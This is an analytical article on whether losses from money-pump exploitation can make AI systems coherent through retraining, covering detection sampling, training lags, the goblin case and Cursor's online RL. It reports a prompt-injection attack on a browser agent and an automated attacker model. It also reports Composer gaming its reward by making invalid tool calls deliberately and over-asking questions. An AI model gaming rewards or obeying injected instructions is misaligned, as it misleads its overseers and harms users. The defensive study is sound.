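# Retraining delays and successor models: can a late penalty for exploitation make AI systems coherent?

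## Coherence, exploitation, and why a penalty must pass through training

According to a coherence argument, inconsistent preferences can cause an agent losses, so the agent, or whoever builds it, has reason to make those preferences consistent. Philosophers use such arguments to work out what rationality requires of people. In the late 2000s, writers on AI safety began using them to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. They reasoned, roughly, that engineering and competition will eliminate any system that others can easily exploit, and that the remaining systems will be coherent.

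The prediction assumes that a loss somehow changes the system that incurs it, or later systems. For today's AI models, this happens slowly and indirectly. A model generally doesn't learn from use, so a loss can have this effect only when the developer retrains the model or trains a replacement.

### Preferences and expected utility

Here, saying that an agent prefers A to B means that it would choose A if offered both. This doesn't require feelings, so software can have preferences as well as people. An agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

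Expected utility is a way of scoring options whose results are uncertain. The philosopher Adam Bales gives a simple case in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023): a bet on a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, so its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Now replace the pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and the coin's odds with the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

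EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the true one, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens in *s* if the agent does *a*. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks an act with the highest total. It need not do the arithmetic. What matters for prediction is whether it behaves as if it did, and an agent whose preferences fit together well enough for that description is *coherent*.

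Mathematicians have proved that an agent fits the description if its preferences satisfy the four axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

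### The money pump

Suppose a software agent is shopping for a laptop on a user's behalf. Laptop A is the fastest and runs for eight hours on a charge, B is slower and runs for ten, and C is the slowest and runs for twelve. The agent follows a seemingly sensible rule: take the faster laptop unless the other lasts more than three hours longer. It therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but it also prefers C to A, because C lasts four hours longer. No utility function U fits these preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).

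Suppose the agent holds A and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. A seller offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each time and ends up holding A again, with the user $3 poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the seller can start over.

This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that returns the agent to its starting point with less money. It is a form of *exploitation*, which means leading an agent, through choices it accepts one at a time, to an outcome worse by its own preferences than one it could have had. The seller is the *exploiter*. An agent can also lose this way without an exploiter. If it prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, it will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* credits this example to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

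The shopping agent judges each swap as though no other were coming. If it knew the whole sequence in advance, it could reason backwards. It would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A and $3 down. It would rather stop at C and $1 down, so it would accept the first swap and refuse the second.

However, foresight does not protect the agent from every seller. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a version in which the seller asks for payment first. With the laptops, the seller asks for $1 to go away and leave the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the seller will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that too, to swap A for C at no charge. The agent reasons backward from the last offer, where it would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That leaves it choosing now between paying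 $1 to keep A and ending up with B. It pays, because it prefers A to B by more than a dollar. It could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but it foresees that it would accept the second.

Real models show some of this incoherence. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then start on the ones they chose, and found that preference cycles are rarer in more capable models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that irrelevant features of a menu can sway a model's choice. This is a problem for a shopping agent because the seller writes the menu.

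### From exploitation to coherence

Bales sets out the simple argument as follows. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such trades, because people will put enormous effort into making them competent, and accepting a guaranteed loss is incompetent. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximized expected utility. Bales adds a further premise to make this conclusion worth knowing, which is that it helps predict what the systems will do.

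Bales thinks each of these premises is false or at least unsupported. One premise links violations of the axioms to losses, but nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, and so on without end. That may be odd, but the agent gets something for each penny and never faces a certain loss.

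The premise that advanced systems will avoid exploitation is not much stronger. Many company boards still decide by majority vote under heavy commercial pressure, even though majority voting can produce the same cycle as the laptop rule: Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. As Bales points out, a weakness does no harm until somebody knows about it, wants to use it and has the means. Anyone who wants to take advantage of an AI system also has other methods, such as feeding it false information or knowing the market better, which work just as well on a perfectly coherent agent.

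Making an AI system coherent also takes effort that could have gone into improving it at, say, finance, and exact maximization over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable. A stranger drawback arises when an AI system helps to design its own successor. If the designer has cyclic preferences like the shopping agent's, a transitive successor must lack at least one of them. Suppose the designer prefers C to A, but the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to replace C with A, which the designer considers worse.

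Any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function. For example, if the shopping agent values a laptop that has been round the circuit at least $3 more than one that has not, it lost nothing by paying $3. The premise therefore helps predict behaviour only if we can say in advance what sort of thing the agent values. That is hard for hypothetical future systems, but much easier for a shopping agent, whose user wants a laptop and wants to keep the money.

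Bales still accepts the weaker claim that pressure against exploitation plausibly pushes AI systems some way toward coherence, especially in situations they are likely to meet, and more so where exploitation is a serious risk. A footnote qualifies this: developers apply the pressure in a training environment, so one might expect systems to be approximately coherent in similar environments. If training never includes swindles, it is unclear why this pressure would make systems much less vulnerable to them.

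### The dispute over coherence theorems

Other versions of the argument make stronger claims. Arbital describes a "large family of coherence theorems" that all point toward expected utility, and readers have often taken this to mean that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is provably exploitable. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the critics Bales cites, objects that no theorem shows this. The theorem behind expected utility derives a utility function from the four axioms and does not involve losses. Money-pump arguments do connect axioms with losses, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent chooses, which may be false of a given AI system.

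The argument from exploitation is weakest for completeness. Suppose the shopping agent has no preference between laptop A and a bicycle. It may be indifferent, in which case $1 off either one would make it prefer that one. Or it may be unable to compare them, in which case $1 off would not create a preference. Its preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function represents them. A seller might get the agent to swap the laptop for the bicycle and then pay $1 to swap back. But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps, and it could avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than what it has already turned down.

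The main reply grants the letter of the objection and disputes its importance. There is a theorem that leads from avoiding self-defeating strategies to expected utility, provided one assumes complete and transitive preferences at the outset, and a summary in English always leaves some of a theorem's assumptions out. Thornley's answer is that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. That seems right, at least for anyone who hoped to get the whole of expected utility theory out of the threat of exploitation. (Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to model behaviour, but does not argue the point at length.)

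This dispute does not affect the shopping agent's cycle, because both sides accept that an agent that will pay for every step around a cycle is open to a money pump. The example is therefore a fair test case for the rest of the argument, which concerns what, if anything, would remove an inconsistency that costs money.

### How an argument could change a machine

A valid argument does not alter anyone's software. Coherence arguments are "not going to fly in from the platonic realm", as Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, puts it. Grace sees three main routes by which they could affect a real system:

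1. The agent has an incentive to reform its own incoherent preferences.
2. The process that produces agents, whether explicit design or selection for success, has an incentive to make them more coherent.
3. Coherent agents have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

Grace works through self-reform and expects the others to be similar, but admits to not having thought them through. In the example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. Suppose the program's internal workings favour a better membership and more money, but weigh the two inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then it is giving money away by its own preferences and has a reason to change, even though an outsider could invent a utility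 function that fits its choices.

An agent can have a reason to become coherent and still not change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, lists four conditions for change. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, rather than conclude that losing money is fine because each trade was good. It must also be able to change its own preferences. Grace calls the resulting force toward coherence real but of unknown strength, and notes that it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

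A deployed language model usually fails the last of these conditions because it cannot rewrite itself. Competition does not change it either. Shoppers may abandon an agent that loses their money, but that agent stays the same, and any improvement has to come from whatever the developer builds next. For present systems, then, coherence depends almost entirely on the process that produces them. Grace mentions this route to coherence but does not work through it in detail.

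It also brings in the developer's motives. AI Impacts observes that the makers of an agent mostly want its preferences to match their own, and it is less clear that they care about coherence beyond that. A developer who hears about the laptop seller wants the refunds to stop, and cares little whether the model ends up with a consistent ranking of laptops.

### Where a model's learning happens

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing nodes and defines a *weight* as the strength of a connection between two of them. A large model is mostly a very long list of these numbers. Training consists of adjusting them. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance.

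Developers train a model in stages. In the first and largest, the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of data, which produces the *base model*. Later training turns the base model into a product, partly by having it imitate examples of good answers and partly through *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. A released model is a checkpoint that the public can use.

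Ordinary use reads the weights without writing to them. Imagine that the laptop seller runs the circuit in 10,000 separate conversations on a Monday and takes $30,000. The model that answers on Tuesday is, number for number, the one that answered on Monday, and it will pay $1 to swap A for C. Within a single conversation it may do better, because the earlier trades are there in the text and it may notice that it has been going in circles. An agent program can also keep notes. But the notes sit outside the weights, and a seller who opens a fresh conversation with some other user's agent meets the original preferences. (A few commercial systems do retrain within hours of use, though this is not how large language models usually work.)

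A person in the same position would lose their own money. In Gustafsson's version of the story, an academic pays a dean $60 in total to switch between three job contracts and end up back with the first, and could in principle reflect on the loss afterwards. The shopping agent has no money of its own, so the loss falls on the user, who may not notice $3. The loss doesn't affect the agent's weights unless somebody uses it in training.

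A loss in use becomes a *penalty*, meaning a training signal that makes the exploited behaviour less likely, only through training. A developer has to learn of the trades, turn them into something a training run can use, and then train either the existing model or a *successor*, a later model that replaces it. How long does this take, from the first exploitative trade to the release of a model whose training took account of it? By then the penalty applies to a different model from the one that made the trades, and the new model may or may not have the same weakness. Can such a late penalty favour coherence, or does it only teach the new model to refuse this particular seller?

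## The steps between a loss in use and a retrained successor

Suppose the laptop seller earns its first dollar today. Before that dollar can affect any model's weights, somebody needs a record of the conversation and has to notice that something went wrong. Then somebody has to work out why the model behaved that way and turn the answer into training examples or a changed reward. The fix has to wait for a training run that is still open to changes. The developer then has to train, test and release the new model, and users have to switch to it. A case can get lost at any of these steps.

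### Which conversations can reach training

According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company by default doesn't train on data from the business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT, or from the API, which other companies' software uses to call a model. Anthropic trains on conversations from its commercial products only if the business customer opts in or sends them as feedback, for example with a thumbs-down button. The opt-in scheme in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* is for sessions in the coding tool Claude Code, so Anthropic wouldn't receive a shopping agent's trades through it.

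A company that sells a shopping agent would normally build it on an API, so both developers would keep the seller's 10,000 conversations out of training unless the seller decided otherwise. If the users had shopped in ordinary ChatGPT, with the setting that lets OpenAI use their conversations switched on, OpenAI would have a record to train on. Customers have good reasons to want their data excluded, but this means that developers learn least directly from the conversations in which agents are most likely to be spending other people's money. Some business customers also control how long OpenAI keeps their data, so a record may be gone before anyone has a reason to look for it.

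These policies restrict the use of the data, but a developer can still learn about the swindle in other ways. A company that notices it can report it, and the developer's staff can then write their own version of the three swaps and train on that. A developer may also monitor traffic that it doesn't train on. With its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI began monitoring all outside use that involves tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, partly to find ways of improving later models. But this kind of monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour, so it may miss an agent that follows its shopping rule and is swindled.

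### Noticing the loss

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one method OpenAI has tried for finding faults that nobody has described to it. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, look for places where the user's mood gets worse, and consider whether the model did something to cause it. They then group the cases to find common themes. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and the assistant's code deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained.

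The search begins with a change in the user's mood, so the method suits losses that upset the user. A user who loses $3 but likes the laptop gives no sign of distress. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users seemed unable to perceive, but I would be surprised if the method found many losses that users didn't know about.

The quality of the judge matters too. GPT-5 did the job better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model, which did it better than o1, then about a year old. Sheahan concludes that o1 wasn't good enough for this kind of audit, so noticing a loss has probably become easier.

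A developer can also review a random sample of traffic, but the rarer a fault is, the less likely the review is to catch it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4. They searched one model reply in each for new kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out traffic from the API, Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They assumed their audit would catch any new fault that turned up at least ten times.

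If a fault occurs in a share *p* of turns, a review of *N* turns finds *N* × *p* cases on average. For a fault in 1 of 100,000 turns, finding ten cases takes about a million turns. A sample of that size will contain ten or more cases only 54% of the time, and a sample of 700,000 turns only 17% of the time. Williams and colleagues wanted no more than a 0.5% chance of missing any one type of fault, which requires an expected 20 cases. Their sample was large enough to meet that standard only for faults in at least 1 of 35,000 turns.

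If a developer reviewed 350,000 turns a week, the rate of that two-week sample, it would need about six weeks to be equally sure of catching a fault that occurs in 1 of 100,000 turns. A fault that occurs in 1 of a million turns would take more than a year.

The laptop seller's busy Monday could easily go undetected. Suppose that all 10,000 conversations took place in ChatGPT, and that it produced a billion replies a day over those two weeks. The 30,000 bad swaps would then make up about 1 in 470,000 replies, and a sample of 700,000 would contain one or two of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

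Random review also gives a $1 mistake the same weight as a $1 million one. Complaints partly make up for this, since a customer who loses $1 million will report it. Small losses spread across many customers are the most likely to escape notice, so a sensible exploiter would try to cause losses of that kind.

### Finding the cause and making a fix

A developer who knows that the agent lost money may still not know why. The agent might have cyclic preferences, or it might have believed a false claim from the seller or lost track of which laptop it held. Each explanation calls for different training examples, and a developer who picks the wrong explanation will train the next model to avoid a mistake that this model never made. The developer may also decide that preventing $3 swindles isn't worth a week of an engineer's time.

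If the case survives, the developer can write examples of an agent refusing the third swap, for the next model to imitate. It can build a reinforcement-learning task in which going round the circuit earns a low score, or remove an existing reward that encourages the agent to accept offers. It can also turn the case into a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes tests built from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. A test shows whether the fault is still there, but it doesn't change the weights, so it produces no penalty until somebody acts on the result.

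Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or other text that the model reads while it works, is the nearest published example of outsiders' tricks going through this step. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, states that the company drew its prompt-injection tests from the same data as its training examples, so known attacks had reached training.

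The GPT-5.6 card scores successive models on their resistance to attacks, where 1 is perfect. For attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2, released a month later. For attacks through search results and function calls, it rose more slowly over eight months, from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568 for GPT-5.2, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family. The scores give only a rough idea of the lag, because they cover attacks OpenAI already knew about and don't show when it first learned of each one.

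A developer can also find weaknesses before anyone loses money. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to invent new attacks, and uses it to look for weaknesses in other models. A weakness found this way before release involves no lag. The longer route, from a loss in use to a retrained successor, applies to exploits that nobody at the developer thought of.

### The wait for a training run

Once the fix is ready, it has to wait for a run that can include it. If runs start every *T* months and the fix is ready at a random moment between two starts, the wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*, so it averages *T*/2. The mean lag is then

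mean lag = time to notice + time to diagnose and prepare a fix + *T*/2 + time from start of training to release

Say that the developer takes a month to notice the laptop trades and another month to diagnose them and prepare a fix. It starts a run every three months, and each run takes three months to become a released model. The mean lag is 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.5 months. It can be as short as five months, if the fix is ready just as a run starts, or as long as eight, if the fix has just missed one. With the average wait, events go like this:

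| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.5 | The developer starts training successor A |
| 0 | The seller runs the first circuit |
| 0.5 | The developer releases A and starts training B |
| 1 | Somebody notices the trades |
| 2 | The fix is ready |
| 3.5 | The developer releases B and starts training C with the fix |
| 6.5 | The developer releases C |

Successors A and B both ship without the fix. A was in training before the seller's first trade, and B's training began six weeks before the fix was ready.

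More frequent training runs would shorten the lag only a little. If the developer tripled the number of runs to one a month and changed nothing else, the mean lag would fall from 6.5 months to 5.5. The average number of successors released without the fix would rise from 1.7 to 5, because more runs would start during the five months when a run is too early to include it (the three months before the first trade and the two months after). Halving the time from the start of training to release would shorten the lag more, by 1.5 months.

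Irregularly spaced runs make the average wait longer. Suppose the gaps between starts alternate between one month and five. The average gap is still three months, but a fix is five times as likely to become ready during a long gap as during a short one, so the average wait rises from 1.5 months to about 2.2.

The delay also depends on where a fix enters training. A developer can add a new reward to the reinforcement-learning stage of a model whose base was finished long ago, but a change to the text the base model learns from has to wait for a new base model, which is likely to take longer. The 6.5 months covers only the cases that get through every step. If there were seven steps and each lost one case in five, only about a fifth of cases would reach a released model.

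### Testing and release

Training on a fix doesn't guarantee that the new model has learned it, so the developer needs to check. OpenAI's simulation method is well suited to this. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with the current model, replace the last reply with one from the new model, and grade the new reply. Among faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated the frequency of a habit called calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

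In principle, the method could replay the laptop seller's third offer and show whether the new model still accepts it. But the sample would have to include one of those conversations, and somebody would have to write a grader for bad trades. Williams and colleagues track 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from lying about tools to sexual content, but not bad trades. Real users may also interact with a successor before its official release. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured deception on traffic from a live comparison test that it ran before launch.

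A developer can find a fault in testing and release the model anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor against prompt injection through function calls. OpenAI also found signs that GPT-5.2 Instant was less resistant to some requests for illicit help, and left the investigation for future updates. These decisions may well have been sensible, since a release contains hundreds of improvements and few companies would hold it back over a small fault. Still, fixing the fault then has to wait for another training run.

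### The goblin case

OpenAI has published one case with enough dates to compare with this model. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded the habit during training, and no outsider was exploiting it. The correction still had to follow the same steps as one for the laptop trades: someone had to notice the habit, find its cause, change the training and wait for a model that could benefit.

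OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in a check of verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

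The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second investigation pointed to the "Nerdy" personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so on average a Nerdy response had almost 80 times as many mentions as any other. OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

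That reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit can spread, especially when a developer reuses a model's answers as training examples. The reward makes mentions of goblins more frequent, some of the answers containing them become examples to imitate, and training on those examples increases the mentions further. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

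The same loop could reinforce the behavior that caused a loss instead of penalizing it. Suppose a developer collects transcripts from its shopping agent, keeps those that end with a satisfied user, and trains the next model to imitate them. The kept transcripts will include some of the laptop trades, since the user got a good laptop and didn't notice the missing $3. The successor then learns to accept the swaps.

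OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When GPT-5.5 came out, it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex as a stopgap.

Noticing and diagnosing the habit took about four months, compared with two in the worked example. Not counting specialized versions, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out between the first measurement and any possible correction in training. GPT-5.6 followed on July 9, 2026. If it was the first model to benefit from the changes, the lag from the first measurement was about eight months.

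An exploit could take more or less time to fix than the goblins did. OpenAI had little reason to hurry over the goblins, and it would presumably move faster if customers were losing money. But the goblins were probably easier to trace than a typical small exploit. Anyone can search for the word "goblin", OpenAI's own staff kept running into it, and the cause lay in the company's own rewards. A swindle leaves no such word to search for, and the swindler has a reason to keep it quiet.

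### How often new models arrive and how long old ones stay

Developers seldom publish when they start training a model, but they do publish release dates. If each release comes from one training run, the average gap between releases will, over time, match the average gap between the starts of runs. The table gives the main GPT releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 and the Claude Opus releases from August 2025 to September 2026.

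| Model | Release | Time since previous row | End of API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 days | April 1, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 days | none listed |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 days | none listed |
| GPT-5.5 | by April 29, 2026 | at most 55 days | none listed |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | at least 71 days | none listed |
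| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | | August 5, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 3 months | January 22, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | about 3 months | not before February 5, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 days | not before April 16, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 days | not before May 28, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 days | not before July 24, 2027 |
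| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | 60 days | not before September 22, 2027 |

The dates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 come from their system cards. The dates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are the first days of Williams and colleagues' traffic samples, and the date for GPT-5.5 is that of the goblin article, when the model was already in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, 2026, exactly a year before the model's earliest retirement date in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was released in September 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its earliest retirement date is in September 2027. The other 2026 dates for Claude were estimated from the earliest retirement dates, assuming the same one-year gap. The 2025 months come from the dates in the models' names.

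On these figures, OpenAI released a main GPT model every 67 days on average, and Anthropic released an Opus model every 57 days during 2026. A gap of two months instead of three would reduce the mean lag in the worked example to six months, and an average of 2.5 successors would ship without the fix. Named releases aren't the only opportunities to add the fix. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names. The least certain number in the example is the three months from start of training to release, because it can't be worked out from release dates alone.

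The lag ends when the developer releases a repaired model, but losses continue while customers still use the old one. In a consumer app, the developer can switch everybody to the new model at once. Businesses that use the API choose a model by name and often stay with it, because a new model may behave differently in software they have already tested. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialized versions, though it can move faster over safety or compliance concerns. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice.

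A customer can therefore use GPT-5 through the API for 16 months after its release. Suppose the laptop seller discovers its trick on the day of release, and a repaired successor arrives 6.5 months later. A shopping agent that stays on GPT-5 until it is shut down remains vulnerable to the trick for another 9.5 months. Some agents will stay that long because nobody is paying attention. Make, a platform on which businesses build automations, told its users that automations running on two retiring OpenAI models would keep working until the models were shut down on August 10, 2026, and then stop.

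A model with downloadable weights has no such deadline. The developer normally gets no record of what a downloaded copy does, and it can't replace a file on somebody else's computer. The computer's owner may install a successor if one exists and they hear about it. Otherwise the copy will keep paying $1 to swap A for C as long as anyone runs it.

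## Hourly retraining and repairs that leave the model unchanged

The 6.5-month lag in the worked example assumes that the developer trains new models only every few months and leaves the old model exposed until the next one is ready. Neither assumption has to hold. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has retrained a model on its users' reactions every few hours. A developer can also stop many losses with an *outside repair*, a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged, such as an added instruction, a filter, a spending limit or a required confirmation.

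### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor first tried rapid retraining on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turned these choices into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

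0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for writing and editing code on request:

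1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor converts these interactions, which amount to billions of words and word fragments, into rewards.
3. The training algorithm works out how to adjust all the model's weights, and Cursor applies the changes.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for signs that it has become worse. One of the tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from the company's own engineering work.
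5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users start to produce data for the next round.

The whole process takes about five hours. It is fast mainly to keep the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced them. Users' reactions are noisy, so training needs large batches of them to make progress even when the data are fresh. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make progress harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

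Cursor checked the results for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares how the versions perform. Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first two measure users' reactions, which the loop trains on, so they are weak evidence about faults that users don't react to.

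Suppose a shopping agent learned this way, users reacted within an hour, no diagnosis was needed, and a new five-hour cycle started every five hours. The earlier formula gives a mean lag of 1 + 0 + 2.5 + 5 = 8.5 hours. A laptop seller who makes $30,000 a day would collect about $10,600 in that time, compared with about $5.9 million in 6.5 months. A single update probably wouldn't remove the habit, but ten would take only about two days.

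Cursor still needs slower training cycles too. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company does most of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions, and it started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Because it didn't start from the latest Composer 1.5 checkpoint, the rapid updates to that model's weights didn't carry over. In a talk recorded in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes how the company turns ratings, comments and A/B tests into new tests and harder training tasks for the next model. In its basic form, this slower loop allows only one big training run at a time.

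Cursor's newer models have also needed large training runs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has bought Cursor, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model the two companies trained together on a new, larger base.

### When the reward is wrong

When a model is retrained quickly, mistakes in the reward also affect it quickly. Composer often makes *tool calls*, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

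Suppose that success scores +1 and failure −1, and that the model has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call avoids this penalty because it removes the example from training. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from asking too many questions. Without intervention, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor saw the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

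Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but a user whose work isn't done will object, so each trick serves as a bug report. This is a fair point about programmers, who usually find out soon whether code works, and Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

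This loop is a worse fit for the laptop trades. Users who haven't noticed losing the $3 would give the agent a good score, so the loop has the same flaw as training on satisfied users' transcripts, but it would reinforce the swaps several times a day.

### Finding attacks before outsiders do

OpenAI has shortened the wait in another way. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack this agent. The attacking model writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to improve the instruction, and repeats this several times before producing a final version.

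In one attack, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new checkpoint against attacks found this way and had released it to all Atlas users by December 22, 2025.

OpenAI shipped this update to a product already in use, without waiting for a new named model or for a user to lose something. It didn't publish the time from discovery to release, so that time can't be compared with Cursor's five hours.

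An automated attacker also finds only the kind of weakness it is rewarded for finding. An attacker rewarded for hijacking the agent would have no reason to try the laptop seller's circuit of trades, which uses no hidden instructions, only offers that the agent is free to refuse. A developer could instead reward the attacker for each dollar it extracts while leaving the agent with the laptop it started with. This would automate the search for money pumps, and it could run before release.

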